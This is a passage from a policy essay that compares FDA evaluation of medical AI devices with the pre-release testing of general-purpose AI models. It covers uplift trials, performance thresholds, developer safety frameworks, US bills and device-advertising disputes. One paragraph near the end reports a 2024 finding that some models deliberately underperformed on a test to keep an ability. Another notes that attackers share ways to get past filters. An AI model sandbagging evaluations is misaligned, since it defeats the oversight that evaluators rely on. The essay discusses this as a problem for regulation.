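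Only 5.2% of participants with the models finished the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without them, or about four people against five. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most of all in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but each of these differences could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

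This offers limited reassurance about beginners using the models of mid-2025. A simple calculation from the completion rates gives a 95% confidence interval from about nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. If the models made no difference, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point increase.

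Sample size matters more in an uplift trial than in a reader study because the developers have opposite incentives. A company that tests too few radiologists will probably miss a real benefit and fail to get its device cleared, so it has a reason to run a large, careful study. An AI developer wants an uplift trial to find no effect, and a small or careless trial is more likely to find none. Uplift trials should therefore copy the tests that CAD companies use to show that a new version is no worse than the old one. The developer would name the largest acceptable increase in advance, and the whole confidence interval would have to fall below it.

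Such a trial wouldn't fit in a 30-day window. The laboratory work alone lasted through the summer of 2025, and developers had released better models before the results came out in February 2026.

### The case for approval before release

The fullest argument for borrowing from the FDA is *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They looked mainly at how the FDA handles its riskiest devices, including new kinds of software. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough, and the regulator could examine the underlying evidence instead of relying on a summary. Mandatory industry fees would pay for the oversight. Part of their reasoning is that other companies build products on a general-purpose model, so a fault missed before release can spread to all those products.

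In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, emphasized the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Companies produce evidence when they can't sell without it, and a regulator loses much of its leverage once a product is in wide use. The institute also stressed that the FDA checks whether a product is both safe and effective, while AI developers seldom have to prove that their products provide any benefit.

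The CAD record supports the point about leverage. VuCOMP ran its reader study because it needed approval. Companies could sell most AI devices without a prospective trial, and very few devices have had one. But requiring companies to produce evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence answers the right question, as ImageChecker's approval showed.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. Their paper *An FDA for AI?* (2024) concerns what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence that depends partly or wholly on the results. They think a simple version of it would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

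- It is hard to say what the product is, because a model changes with its tools, training and settings.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, so it is unclear what an experiment should measure.
- Harm may spread from one person or system to others, unlike the side effects of most drugs.
- Many companies may share the work of building, adapting and distributing one AI system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for the licence.

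Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation first and to improve the tests, because an approval can't be more reliable than the experiments it is based on.

By that standard, hacking is the best place to start. Just Security argues that the June order already contains most of what a mandatory system would need in this field, including a benchmark and a threshold, and that making it binding is now a political choice. It says a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". This is persuasive for American companies, but less so for foreign ones. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the American centre assessed it but had no say over its release.

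### Delay, political leverage and speech

President Trump gave the usual argument against longer reviews when he called off the May signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to PBS News, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Delay can also hurt patients and other users. AutoPap's second application took 23 months, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

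Many AI tests are automatic, however, and a government can run them while the developer finishes its own. A delay can also improve cybersecurity. If hospitals and banks get a model a month before the public does, they can use it to find and fix their weaknesses before criminals can use it to attack them. This benefit justifies a delay of weeks but not of nine months, especially if a foreign competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

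The objection about political leverage is harder to answer. A regulator that can block a model can use that power to punish a company the government dislikes, and Londoño thinks an FDA for AI would probably do so. He also thinks the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons. But he concedes that a formal process set up by Congress would protect companies more than they are protected now, because officials would have to publish reasons and allow appeals. The Fable episode supports that concession. The government had leverage over Anthropic even without a licensing law, and the company had no clear procedure for contesting the decision. A law could also limit the grounds for blocking a model, for instance to measured hacking ability, although it couldn't prevent every abuse.

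General-purpose models write essays, jokes and political arguments, so a regulator with the power to block their release could gain power over what people can say or read. A program that marks mammograms doesn't raise this concern. Limiting review to a few dangerous capabilities would help, because a test of whether a model can break into a computer doesn't depend on the political views in its output. That limit would be harder to keep if the regulator also had to judge matters such as misinformation, on which people disagree for political reasons.

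### Many uses and rare harms

A company that wants to sell a device for a new use has to give the FDA new evidence, as NeoPath did for AutoPap. People can use a general-purpose model for new tasks without anyone applying for approval. Its developer can prohibit some uses, but people who want to misuse the model will ignore the prohibition, and honest users will find uses the developer never thought of.

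Evaluators deal with this by testing for particular dangers instead of particular jobs. This is sensible, but it leaves out the benefits, which the FDA weighs against the risks. The agency accepted the extra false alarms from Genius Cervical AI because it judged that detecting more lesions outweighed them. Nobody has a comparable estimate of a general-purpose model's benefits, and a dangerous ability is often useful as well. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them, so the test score alone isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

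When a product has one stated job, such as using a general-purpose model to summarise scans, a regulator can still ask the questions about accuracy and benefit that it asks about detection devices. Device-style evaluation fits these products fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the general-purpose models they are built on.

Rare harms are harder to measure than errors in breast screening, where cancers are common enough to count and follow-up eventually shows which women had one. Suppose a model gave decisive help with a catastrophe once in every ten million conversations. If testers saw no such case in *n* conversations, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 30 million conversations without a case to rule out a rate of one in ten million. They would also need some way to recognise decisive help when it occurred. They would have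 no equivalent of a biopsy or follow-up to confirm it, because nobody can ethically wait to see whether an attack succeeds.

Testers therefore measure steps on the way to the harm, as Hong and colleagues did. In the FDA's 1994 terms, these measurements are surrogates, as is having experts reread a slide. The agency could accept that surrogate for Pap smears partly because doctors already knew how abnormal cells relate to cancer. There are no past AI-assisted catastrophes from which to learn how well success on the steps predicts success at causing the harm.

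### Misuse and behaviour under test

CAD companies report average performance, which makes sense because no patient is trying to defeat the software. An attacker looks for the worst case and can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban a user who keeps trying. But attackers also share what works, so thousands of people can quickly start using a method that one person found to get past the filter. The pre-release test result would then be out of date, even though the developer had changed nothing.

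A test before release can therefore show how much effort the testers needed to get past the safeguards, but it can't guarantee that an error rate will last. Device regulation offers little help with this. Its closest parallel is the cybersecurity testing that the FDA expects from CAD manufacturers, but that testing concerns attacks on the device, not the use of the device to attack someone else.

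The last difference is that a general-purpose AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. A locked CAD program puts the same marks on the same image in a trial as in a clinic, though the radiologists in reader studies behave differently because they know the cases are part of a test. Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove their arithmetic ability. If a model can do this during an evaluation, a low score on a dangerous task no longer proves that it lacks the ability. Device trials use blinding to keep results from influencing the people who take part, but they have not needed to conceal the test from the CAD software.

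## Who sets the threshold a product must meet

After a test, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. US device law rarely gives a number for this decision. Even the special controls for CAD devices list what a company must measure but set no minimum score.

A company with a new kind of device can propose a performance goal, such as a sensitivity of 85%, and ask for the FDA's comments before the study begins. If clinicians already do the same job, the company can instead propose a non-inferiority margin, the most by which the device may do worse than the clinicians. Once a device is on the market, its results become the level the FDA expects from products that use it as a predicate.

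A margin that looks small can still allow a lot of harm. In the national data that Onega and colleagues analysed, radiologists caught 87.4% of 3,018 cancers, and software five percentage points less sensitive would have missed about 150 more. The margin in the Swedish MASAI trial was 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women at the control group's rate.

A margin also makes the threshold depend on how well the human readers perform. At one laboratory in the Genius Cervical AI trial, manual readers caught 54.4% of the slides that were high-grade or worse, so software five points worse would have missed about half of those slides.

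### Estimates and lower limits

Two people can agree on a goal of 85% sensitivity and still disagree about whether a device has met it. Suppose a trial includes 200 people with a disease, and the device detects it in 176 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 92%. If the estimate has to reach 85%, the device passes. If the lower limit of the interval has to reach 85%, the device fails. To pass, it would have to detect the disease in about 180 people.

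If a regulator compares only the estimated sensitivity with the 85% goal, some poor devices will pass. In a trial with 200 cases, a device whose true sensitivity is only 82% has about a 16% chance of scoring 85% or more. Requiring the lower confidence limit to meet the goal stops many good devices, since one with a true sensitivity of 88% has only about a 22% chance of passing. The company could raise that chance to 80% by enrolling about 1,050 people with the disease, roughly five times as many. A regulator that insists on the lower limit therefore requires either a much larger trial or a device well above the stated goal.

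### The goals for IDx-DR

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether the disease is more than mild. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, so nobody at the clinic is likely to catch a mistake. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

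The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints, statistics and design. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnoses from wider and more detailed images than the program received. The goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

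The FDA's summary, republished in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the two goals to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The first reason is about what the trial could measure, and the second doesn't explain why the requirements were set at that level. Neither reason shows how much more sight people would lose at a sensitivity of 80% than at 90%.

The formal statistical test was also easier than the goals suggest. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers used the 85% figure to choose the sample size, calculating that 149 people with the disease would give at least an 85% chance of success if the true sensitivity was 85%. They eventually had 198, and detecting the disease in about 161 of them (81%) would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

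After a statistical adjustment, the sensitivity was 87.2%, with a confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore provided good evidence that IDx-DR detects more than 75% of cases, but it did not establish that the program detects more than 85%. According to the published abstract, the system exceeded a "superiority" endpoint of 85%, but only the estimate was above that figure. The claim about specificity is better supported, because the lower limit of its confidence interval, 88.3%, was above the goal.

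Missing data could also have changed the result. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% goal but still high enough to pass the formal test.

Even so, the FDA had reasonable grounds for accepting this level of accuracy. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that the program misses. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. A fixed goal was much more demanding than a comparison with those ophthalmologists could have been. If IDx had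 only needed to come within ten points of the weakest group, it could have sold a program that missed three-quarters of cases.

### How one result becomes the next threshold

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR created a category for software that screens for eye disease. The category's special controls require companies to report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values with confidence intervals, but they set no minimum values. The most obvious benchmark for a later applicant was IDx-DR's own results.

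The manufacturer, by then called Digital Diagnostics, used that benchmark for its own update. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists the acceptance criterion for the 2022 version as substantial equivalence to the previous version. The company tested the update on data from the original 2017 trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7%, so the same trial supplied both the standard and the test cases. If the first version had performed unusually well on those patients by chance, the comparison could not have revealed it.

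The FDA can clear a device that misses a performance goal. According to Innolitics, it cleared the AEYE system for detecting retinopathy although the system's specificity with two images per eye fell slightly below the company's own goal. The company argued in its submission that this "does not involve any risks", because sensitivity was high and patients with the disease would not be missed. That claim is too strong, because false alarms send healthy people to specialists, and a program that referred everybody would have perfect sensitivity but no value. Still, for a small shortfall, the FDA's decision is easy to defend on the reasoning it used for IDx-DR.

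A fixed performance goal is also of little use unless the test is fixed too. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including better reference images in the trial and less selective recruitment. A company that could choose its own test set could meet an 85% goal with a program that would miss it on a different test set.

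In November 2009, Maryellen Giger, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, proposed to the FDA's radiology advisers that an independent institute keep common test sets and establish a minimum standalone performance for CADe devices, based on published data and a cooperative study. Medical Device Daily (2009) reports that the advisers thought a new program could be allowed to produce more false positives than its predicate, up to some statistical limit, but left the FDA to set that limit.

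### The dispute over SecondLook

If nobody has written down what evidence is enough, the regulator's own staff may disagree about it. This happened with SecondLook Digital, iCAD's mammography CAD program. iCAD already sold the software, mainly for GE's digital mammography machines, and wanted to sell it for Fujifilm's, which used a different technology, computed radiography. The FDA had to decide whether testing the software alone was enough for the new machines or whether it also had to be tested with radiologists using it.

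Some of what happened is disputed. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that set out the case of the FDA scientists who opposed approval, said that between three and eight agency experts reviewed iCAD's data three times over 16 months and unanimously recommended against approval each time. AP (2009) reported that the scientists counted five such recommendations since 2006 in a letter, but they were referring to mammography CAD devices in general, so the larger number may include other products.

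POGO also wrote in its letter that the director of the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation agreed with the reviewers in September 2007 but began to move towards approval that December, with no new data in the official file to explain the change.

The FDA's radiology advisory panel met on March 4 and 5, 2008, to discuss methods for testing CAD devices in general, not to decide on SecondLook (Federal Register, 2008). AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* (2008) reported that manufacturers hoped for clearer rules because the FDA had neither approved nor refused the applications they submitted in 2007.

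The panel's advice partly supported both sides. Medical Device Daily reported a consensus that standalone testing was "necessary but not sufficient" for a new CAD system. The acting chairman, Leonard Glassman, said the tests needed for software moving to another company's mammography machine depended on when the program entered the image processing. Standalone tests might be enough if it entered late, but reader studies might be necessary if it entered early. He was reluctant to say how large a software change had to be to require a comparison with human readers, and called this a judgement for the FDA.

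The meeting probably had little effect on SecondLook. In March 2008 iCAD's chief executive, Ken Ferry, told investors that the office director had already emailed the company that the FDA would approve the program, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *iCAD prepares CR mammography CAD for market* (2008). iCAD and the FDA had been discussing the label since mid-February, and the FDA returned its edits the day before the panel met. iCAD (2008) announced the approval on April 4.

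The scientists complained to the FDA's commissioner in May 2008, then to Congress, and in January 2009 to President-elect Obama's transition team. In their letter to the transition team, they accused the director and her subordinates of "ordering, coercing, and intimidating" staff to recommend approval and of retaliating against those who refused, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Staffers To Obama* (2009).

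Days later, The New York Times reported that a congressman had telephoned an FDA supervisor about the application (republished by Orr as *In F.D.A. Files, Claims of Leniency*). The congressman, Christopher Shays, was a Connecticut Republican who had represented the district where Fujifilm's medical company was based. He said he had asked only for a final decision, not for approval of the program. Fujifilm said it had asked local congressional offices for help getting clarification about the process.

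The order of events doesn't show whether the call influenced the decision. The Times reported that the call took place about a year before its article, which would be roughly January 2008. If POGO is right that the director began to change her position in December, she may have done so before Shays called.

The inspector general of the FDA's parent department investigated the scientists' wider complaints twice. In February 2010, investigators concluded that they had found no evidence of prohibited personnel practices, retaliation or violations of law (quoted in POGO, 2010). A second inquiry that October again found no evidence of retaliation, Perrone (2010) reported for the Associated Press in *Feds dismiss misconduct claims at FDA device unit*.

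| Allegation | Reply | Inspector general's reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Managers coerced reviewers and retaliated against them | Not reported | No evidence of retaliation |
| The director did not properly document her reasons for overruling the reviewers | Not reported | No material violation of the documentation rules, according to an email from the head of the FDA's device centre |
| iCAD never tested the program with radiologists under the intended conditions of use | iCAD said it had done all the appropriate testing | None reported |
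| A congressman's call led to the approval | Shays said he had asked only for a decision | None reported |

POGO objected that the first investigation had looked only for crimes, while most of the complaints were about violations of agency rules and poor management. The inspector general's office had itself described many of the issues as administrative and outside the scope of a criminal investigation. POGO said the second inquiry relied mainly on files from the first, and it believed the investigator had not interviewed any of the scientists. One of them, Julian Nicholas, told the Associated Press that nobody from the office had ever interviewed him.

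These weaknesses in the investigations are serious, but they don't prove the allegations of coercion and political influence. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had said earlier that it had received "compelling evidence" for the charges, but that is not a finding that they were true. It is much clearer that a manager overruled the reviewers, since none of the published replies denied it. FDA managers are allowed to do that.

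Later inquiries dealt more with how the FDA recorded such disagreements. In 2015 the US Special Counsel closed a related case about other devices, including a Carestream mammography machine, without substantiating the claims of misconduct, but the inspector general found that some material was missing from the approval files (Brennan, 2015, *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated*). In another report, the inspector general urged the FDA to train staff in resolving scientific disputes and to make specific people responsible for documenting them, and the FDA agreed (Health Imaging, *HHS pushes FDA for clarity on internal disputes over device approvals*).

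None of the reported findings settled whether SecondLook had needed a reader study. The industry had the opposite complaint from the scientists. A representative of the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, a trade association, told the 2009 panel that a small minority of FDA staff had held up new products for three years by demanding clinical studies for nearly every submission. He estimated that companies had filed 10 to 20 applications for new CAD products since October 2006 and that none had succeeded, apparently not counting SecondLook's move to Fujifilm machines.

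Both complaints would have been easier to judge if the FDA had said in advance when a CAD program needed a reader study. Even the experts were unsure when one was needed. By November 2009, Glassman had backed away from his own panel's conclusion that reader studies should be the primary analysis.

### Thresholds that AI developers write

Developers of general-purpose AI set their own thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

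Like a special control, a threshold defined only as "meaningful" identifies what to measure without giving a passing score. Suppose a developer had decided before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that it would accept at most a doubling of beginners' success rate. The models would have passed if judged by the estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, but failed if judged by the upper limit of the interval around it, 2.62. Because "meaningful" has no number attached, a developer can decide what it means after seeing the results.

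Developers can also change the thresholds. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

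Developers sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold, since tests improve and some dangers turn out to be smaller than expected. But a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that an inconvenient threshold was a mistake. IDx could not have quietly lowered its goal after seeing the results, because it had already discussed the goal with the FDA.

Lawmakers have mostly let developers set these thresholds but required them to write the thresholds down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that these repeatedly require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, often with parts removed, and assess and reduce the risks of severe harm.

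The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further on thresholds. For each serious risk, a developer that signs the code normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer has to justify how it uses these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also has to allow a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks are not acceptable.

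This is fairly similar to how a device company proposes a performance goal. A developer must send its framework to the EU's AI Office but can release a model without the office's agreement. The AI Act does allow the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply.

### Who could block a release under US proposals

Testing under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary for developers, but several proposals in Congress would create firmer duties.

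In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. It would put new duties on the most powerful AI developers and freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill in September, but Semafor reported that they had not released the text.

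In June, Anthropic proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The rules would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

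The computing threshold decides which developers must follow the rules, much as a device's class decides its route to market, but it doesn't measure whether a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might work better.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have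 to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft is unusual in containing numbers, but they measure harm, which a test of a model's ability before release does not. If an evaluator finds that a model makes a novice twice as likely to complete a laboratory procedure, nobody has a reliable way to convert that result into expected deaths. IDx-DR had the opposite problem, a clear test score with no stated link to how many people would lose their sight. A court would probably find a test score easier to apply than a figure for harm.

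The word "imminent" could also exclude many of the cases that worry people most. The participants in Hong's trial worked on their tasks all summer, and someone who wanted to make a weapon would need even longer. So a judge might reasonably conclude that the danger from an unreleased model was real but not imminent. The reported terms also don't specify how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, but it's unclear whether that would count.

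Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism the company said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

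Anthropic's draft would also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas device law puts it on the manufacturer. A new CAD program stays off the market if the evidence for it is weak, but a developer could release a model unless the government showed that it was dangerous. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, a fair concern after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. It would also give them less reason to run tests that might produce evidence against their models.

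### Developers or regulators

The best arguments for letting developers set thresholds are that they know more about their models and can act faster. They can study a model during training, and they often learn about a new ability before outsiders do. They can also revise a threshold within days. By contrast, an FDA official warned at the March 2008 panel that guidance on testing CAD devices might take two years, and the final version took four.

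A regulator that wrote a numerical threshold into law now might also choose the wrong one and take years to correct it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

The main arguments for having a regulator set the threshold are independence and comparability. Unlike a developer, a regulator has no product to sell and doesn't lose money if a model fails. Regulators can come under other pressures, including from politicians, as the scientists alleged in the SecondLook case. A regulator can also require every developer to use the same test. Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, told the 2008 panel that sensitivity and specificity were "not comparable if estimated in separate studies", and IDx-DR's ten-point drop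 between the laboratory and the clinic supports him. If two AI developers each report passing their own biology threshold on their own questions, the public has very little basis for comparing their models.

On balance, the device record favours having developers and regulators set thresholds together, at least while the tests are still changing. Developers could propose the thresholds, since they know the most about the models, and a regulator could accept or reject each proposal before seeing the results. IDx and the FDA did something similar, and Congress did not have to choose the 85% figure. The two sides would also have to agree on the test, and on whether the estimate or the limit of its confidence interval must meet the threshold. Otherwise a developer could pass by using an easy test or a small one.

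A regulator should also be able to depart from an agreed threshold, because nobody can anticipate everything when setting one. The FDA did so for the AEYE system, and in 1996 its advisers rejected AutoPap for primary screening although it had performed well at quality control. But if officials overrule their evaluators, they should publish the scientific reasons at the time. The FDA did not resolve its disagreement over SecondLook in public, which left both the scientists and the company with accusations that outsiders could not properly check.

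## How manufacturers' claims are checked

A company usually tests its own product against the threshold it wants to meet. IDx paid for the trial of IDx-DR, and Cytyc and VuCOMP produced the evidence for their own products. The same company later writes the brochures and advertisements, where it can greatly overstate a modest result.

### Checks on the studies

The FDA's guidance on protocols set in advance, blinded readers and separate test cases helps limit this conflict of interest. But the company often holds the test cases itself, so the FDA's advice to log every use of them works only if the company keeps an honest log.

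FDA inspectors can visit the clinics that took part in a study and compare patient records with the data the company submitted. They do this routinely for PMA applications but much less often for 510(k)s, the route most CAD software now takes. For a 510(k), the company must state that its submission is truthful and omits no material fact, and lying to the agency is a crime.

These checks catch invented data more reliably than they catch studies that companies never submit to the FDA. US law generally doesn't require companies to register reader studies that use stored images. If a company runs two such studies and the first goes badly, the public will probably never hear about the first.

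### What a company may say about a device

When the FDA authorises a device, it also limits what the company can claim. A company that promotes a device for a use outside its label is in effect selling a product the agency hasn't reviewed. NeoPath could not legally have advertised AutoPap for primary screening before May 1998, although laboratories already had the machine for quality control. The FDA regulates the labelling of all devices, including packaging and manuals. For most devices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, regulates advertising.

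A home pregnancy test, a class II device like most CAD software, illustrates these limits. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the history in *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GmbH* (2016). SPD's Clearblue test estimated how many weeks had passed since the woman ovulated. Doctors count a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, about two weeks earlier, so when a doctor would say a woman was three weeks pregnant, the test would show about one week.

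The FDA raised this problem in August 2012 and told SPD to remove the phrase "Also Tells You How Far Along You Are" from the box. That December it cleared the test on several conditions. SPD had to print a chart converting the result into a doctor's estimate, and could not describe the result as "weeks pregnant". The required statement of use also listed things the test could not do, such as monitor how a pregnancy was progressing.

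SPD began selling the test in August 2013, and the FDA soon objected to the packaging. The FDA also ordered the company to stop airing a television commercial that did not fully convey the test's limitations, according to *Church & Dwight Co. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics* (2015), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog. The agency eventually accepted an internet-only version that showed the whole statement of use on a blank screen.

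SPD's main competitor sued under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. The trial court found both the original and the revised packaging misleading, and relied on a consumer survey for its finding about the revised version. It ordered SPD to issue corrective notices, and the appeals court upheld the decision in September 2016, three years after the launch.

Competitors can help check a manufacturer's claims because they understand the product and lose sales when a rival exaggerates, but they also have reasons to exaggerate the rival's faults. The Gray Sheet's *Cytyc Cites FDA Warning Letter In Second Infringement Action Against TriPath* describes another suit between competitors, in which Cytyc objected to TriPath's claim that its slide-preparation product gave better results than the ordinary Pap smear.

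### PAPNET's sales campaign

Neuromedical Systems had approval to sell PAPNET only for rechecking slides that a person had read as normal, but it could still market the device widely. In June 1996, the trade magazine In Vivo described the company as seeking demand among doctors and consumers while its rival concentrated on laboratories (In Vivo, 1996). That autumn the company offered free tests to poor women at ten academic centres (University of Florida, 1996). The programme may have helped thousands of women, but it also introduced PAPNET to doctors at these influential institutions.

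The university's announcement said that ordinary screening might miss as many as a third of cases with abnormal cells, which made a second look sound more valuable than it could be. *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk*, a Relias Media article for hospital risk managers, cites a National Institutes of Health report that put the miss rate at about 20% even for skilled technicians. About half of those misses came from poor samples, which PAPNET couldn't fix, so even a perfect rechecking device could have recovered only about ten of every 100 abnormal cases.

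In Britain, the company selling PAPNET charged women a £100 registration fee and £45 per test, and offered family doctors £10 for each smear they took, according to The Independent's *Private smear test criticised by doctors*. Its sales teams approached women in senior company jobs and reminded them that the free National Health Service test was sometimes inaccurate. The company said PAPNET's greater accuracy brought "peace of mind". That claim is hard to test, because a woman could feel reassured by a second reading that found nothing even if the reading was poor.

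The company also made measurable claims. CancerNetwork's *Pap Smear Refined* reports a 1997 study of more than 16,000 smears in which PAPNET found ten times as many missed abnormal smears as manually rereading an equal number would have. Laurie Mango, an officer of the company, ran the study with two doctors from a medical school. Koss and colleagues had estimated a similar gain at about half that size, while the military pathologists under O'Leary found only a slight advantage over manual rescreening. Differences between patients and laboratories could explain some of the variation, but a doctor who saw only the company's figure would have expected far too much.

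The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said that PAPNET and similar systems "cannot be recommended based on costs and the lack of sufficient data", according to Relias Media's *ACOG doesn't endorse automated Pap smears*. Its members had a strong reason to want the technology to work, because Pap smears and related slides made up a third of malpractice cases in one branch of pathology in 1994 and 77% of the money paid out.

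That fear of lawsuits could help sell tests even if no one made a false statement. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* reports a warning from ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical products, that doctors might worry about liability once a pathologist had told them about automated screening. They might then offer PAPNET to patients mainly for legal protection. A Florida clinic considered the system in August 1997 partly for this reason. It declined after its pathologists did not endorse the idea, and because patients would probably have had to pay about $40 each. Citeline's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* later reported that Neuromedical was struggling to keep laboratories interested.

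### Cytyc v. Neuromedical Systems

In May 1996 the FDA approved Cytyc's ThinPrep, a method of collecting cells and preparing slides, as an alternative to the ordinary Pap smear. Cytyc then asked the agency to look at the trial data again, and the FDA agreed that the company could call ThinPrep significantly more effective than the smear (*FDA approves claims for ThinPrep Pap test*, 1997), a claim that later proved useful in court.

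Cytyc sued Neuromedical for disparaging ThinPrep, and Neuromedical countersued, challenging 30 of Cytyc's statements. In *Cytyc Corp. v. Neuromedical Systems, Inc* (1998), the Southern District of New York decided which of Neuromedical's claims could go forward. Neuromedical argued that the trials behind ThinPrep's approval were "seriously flawed" because they included too few cases of invasive cancer and did not reflect normal use. The judge did not decide whether this was true, but held that either way, statements matching the substance of what the FDA had approved could not support a false-advertising claim.

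The match did not have to be close.

| Cytyc's statement | Wording the FDA had approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep "identified more positive cases than the Pap smear" | Significantly more effective at detecting low-grade and more severe lesions | Protected |
| Its slides are "more accurate and easier to screen" | Specimen quality is significantly improved | Protected |
| Better diagnostic quality, "resulting in better patient outcome" | Significantly more effective at detecting lesions | Protected |
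| It helps identify cell types "faster, easier and more accurately" | None on speed or ease | Neuromedical could pursue the claim |

The judge ruled out 14 of the 30 statements, some because they were only opinion or sales talk, such as the claim that ThinPrep was the new "Gold Standard". He let Neuromedical try to prove that the statement about speed was false, but did not decide whether it was. He also criticised Neuromedical for quoting Cytyc misleadingly.

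The third row is the most troubling because the ruling let Cytyc advertise better patient outcomes based on approved wording about detection. Finding more lesions on slides is a surrogate for helping patients, and the FDA had told manufacturers in 1994 that the two were different.

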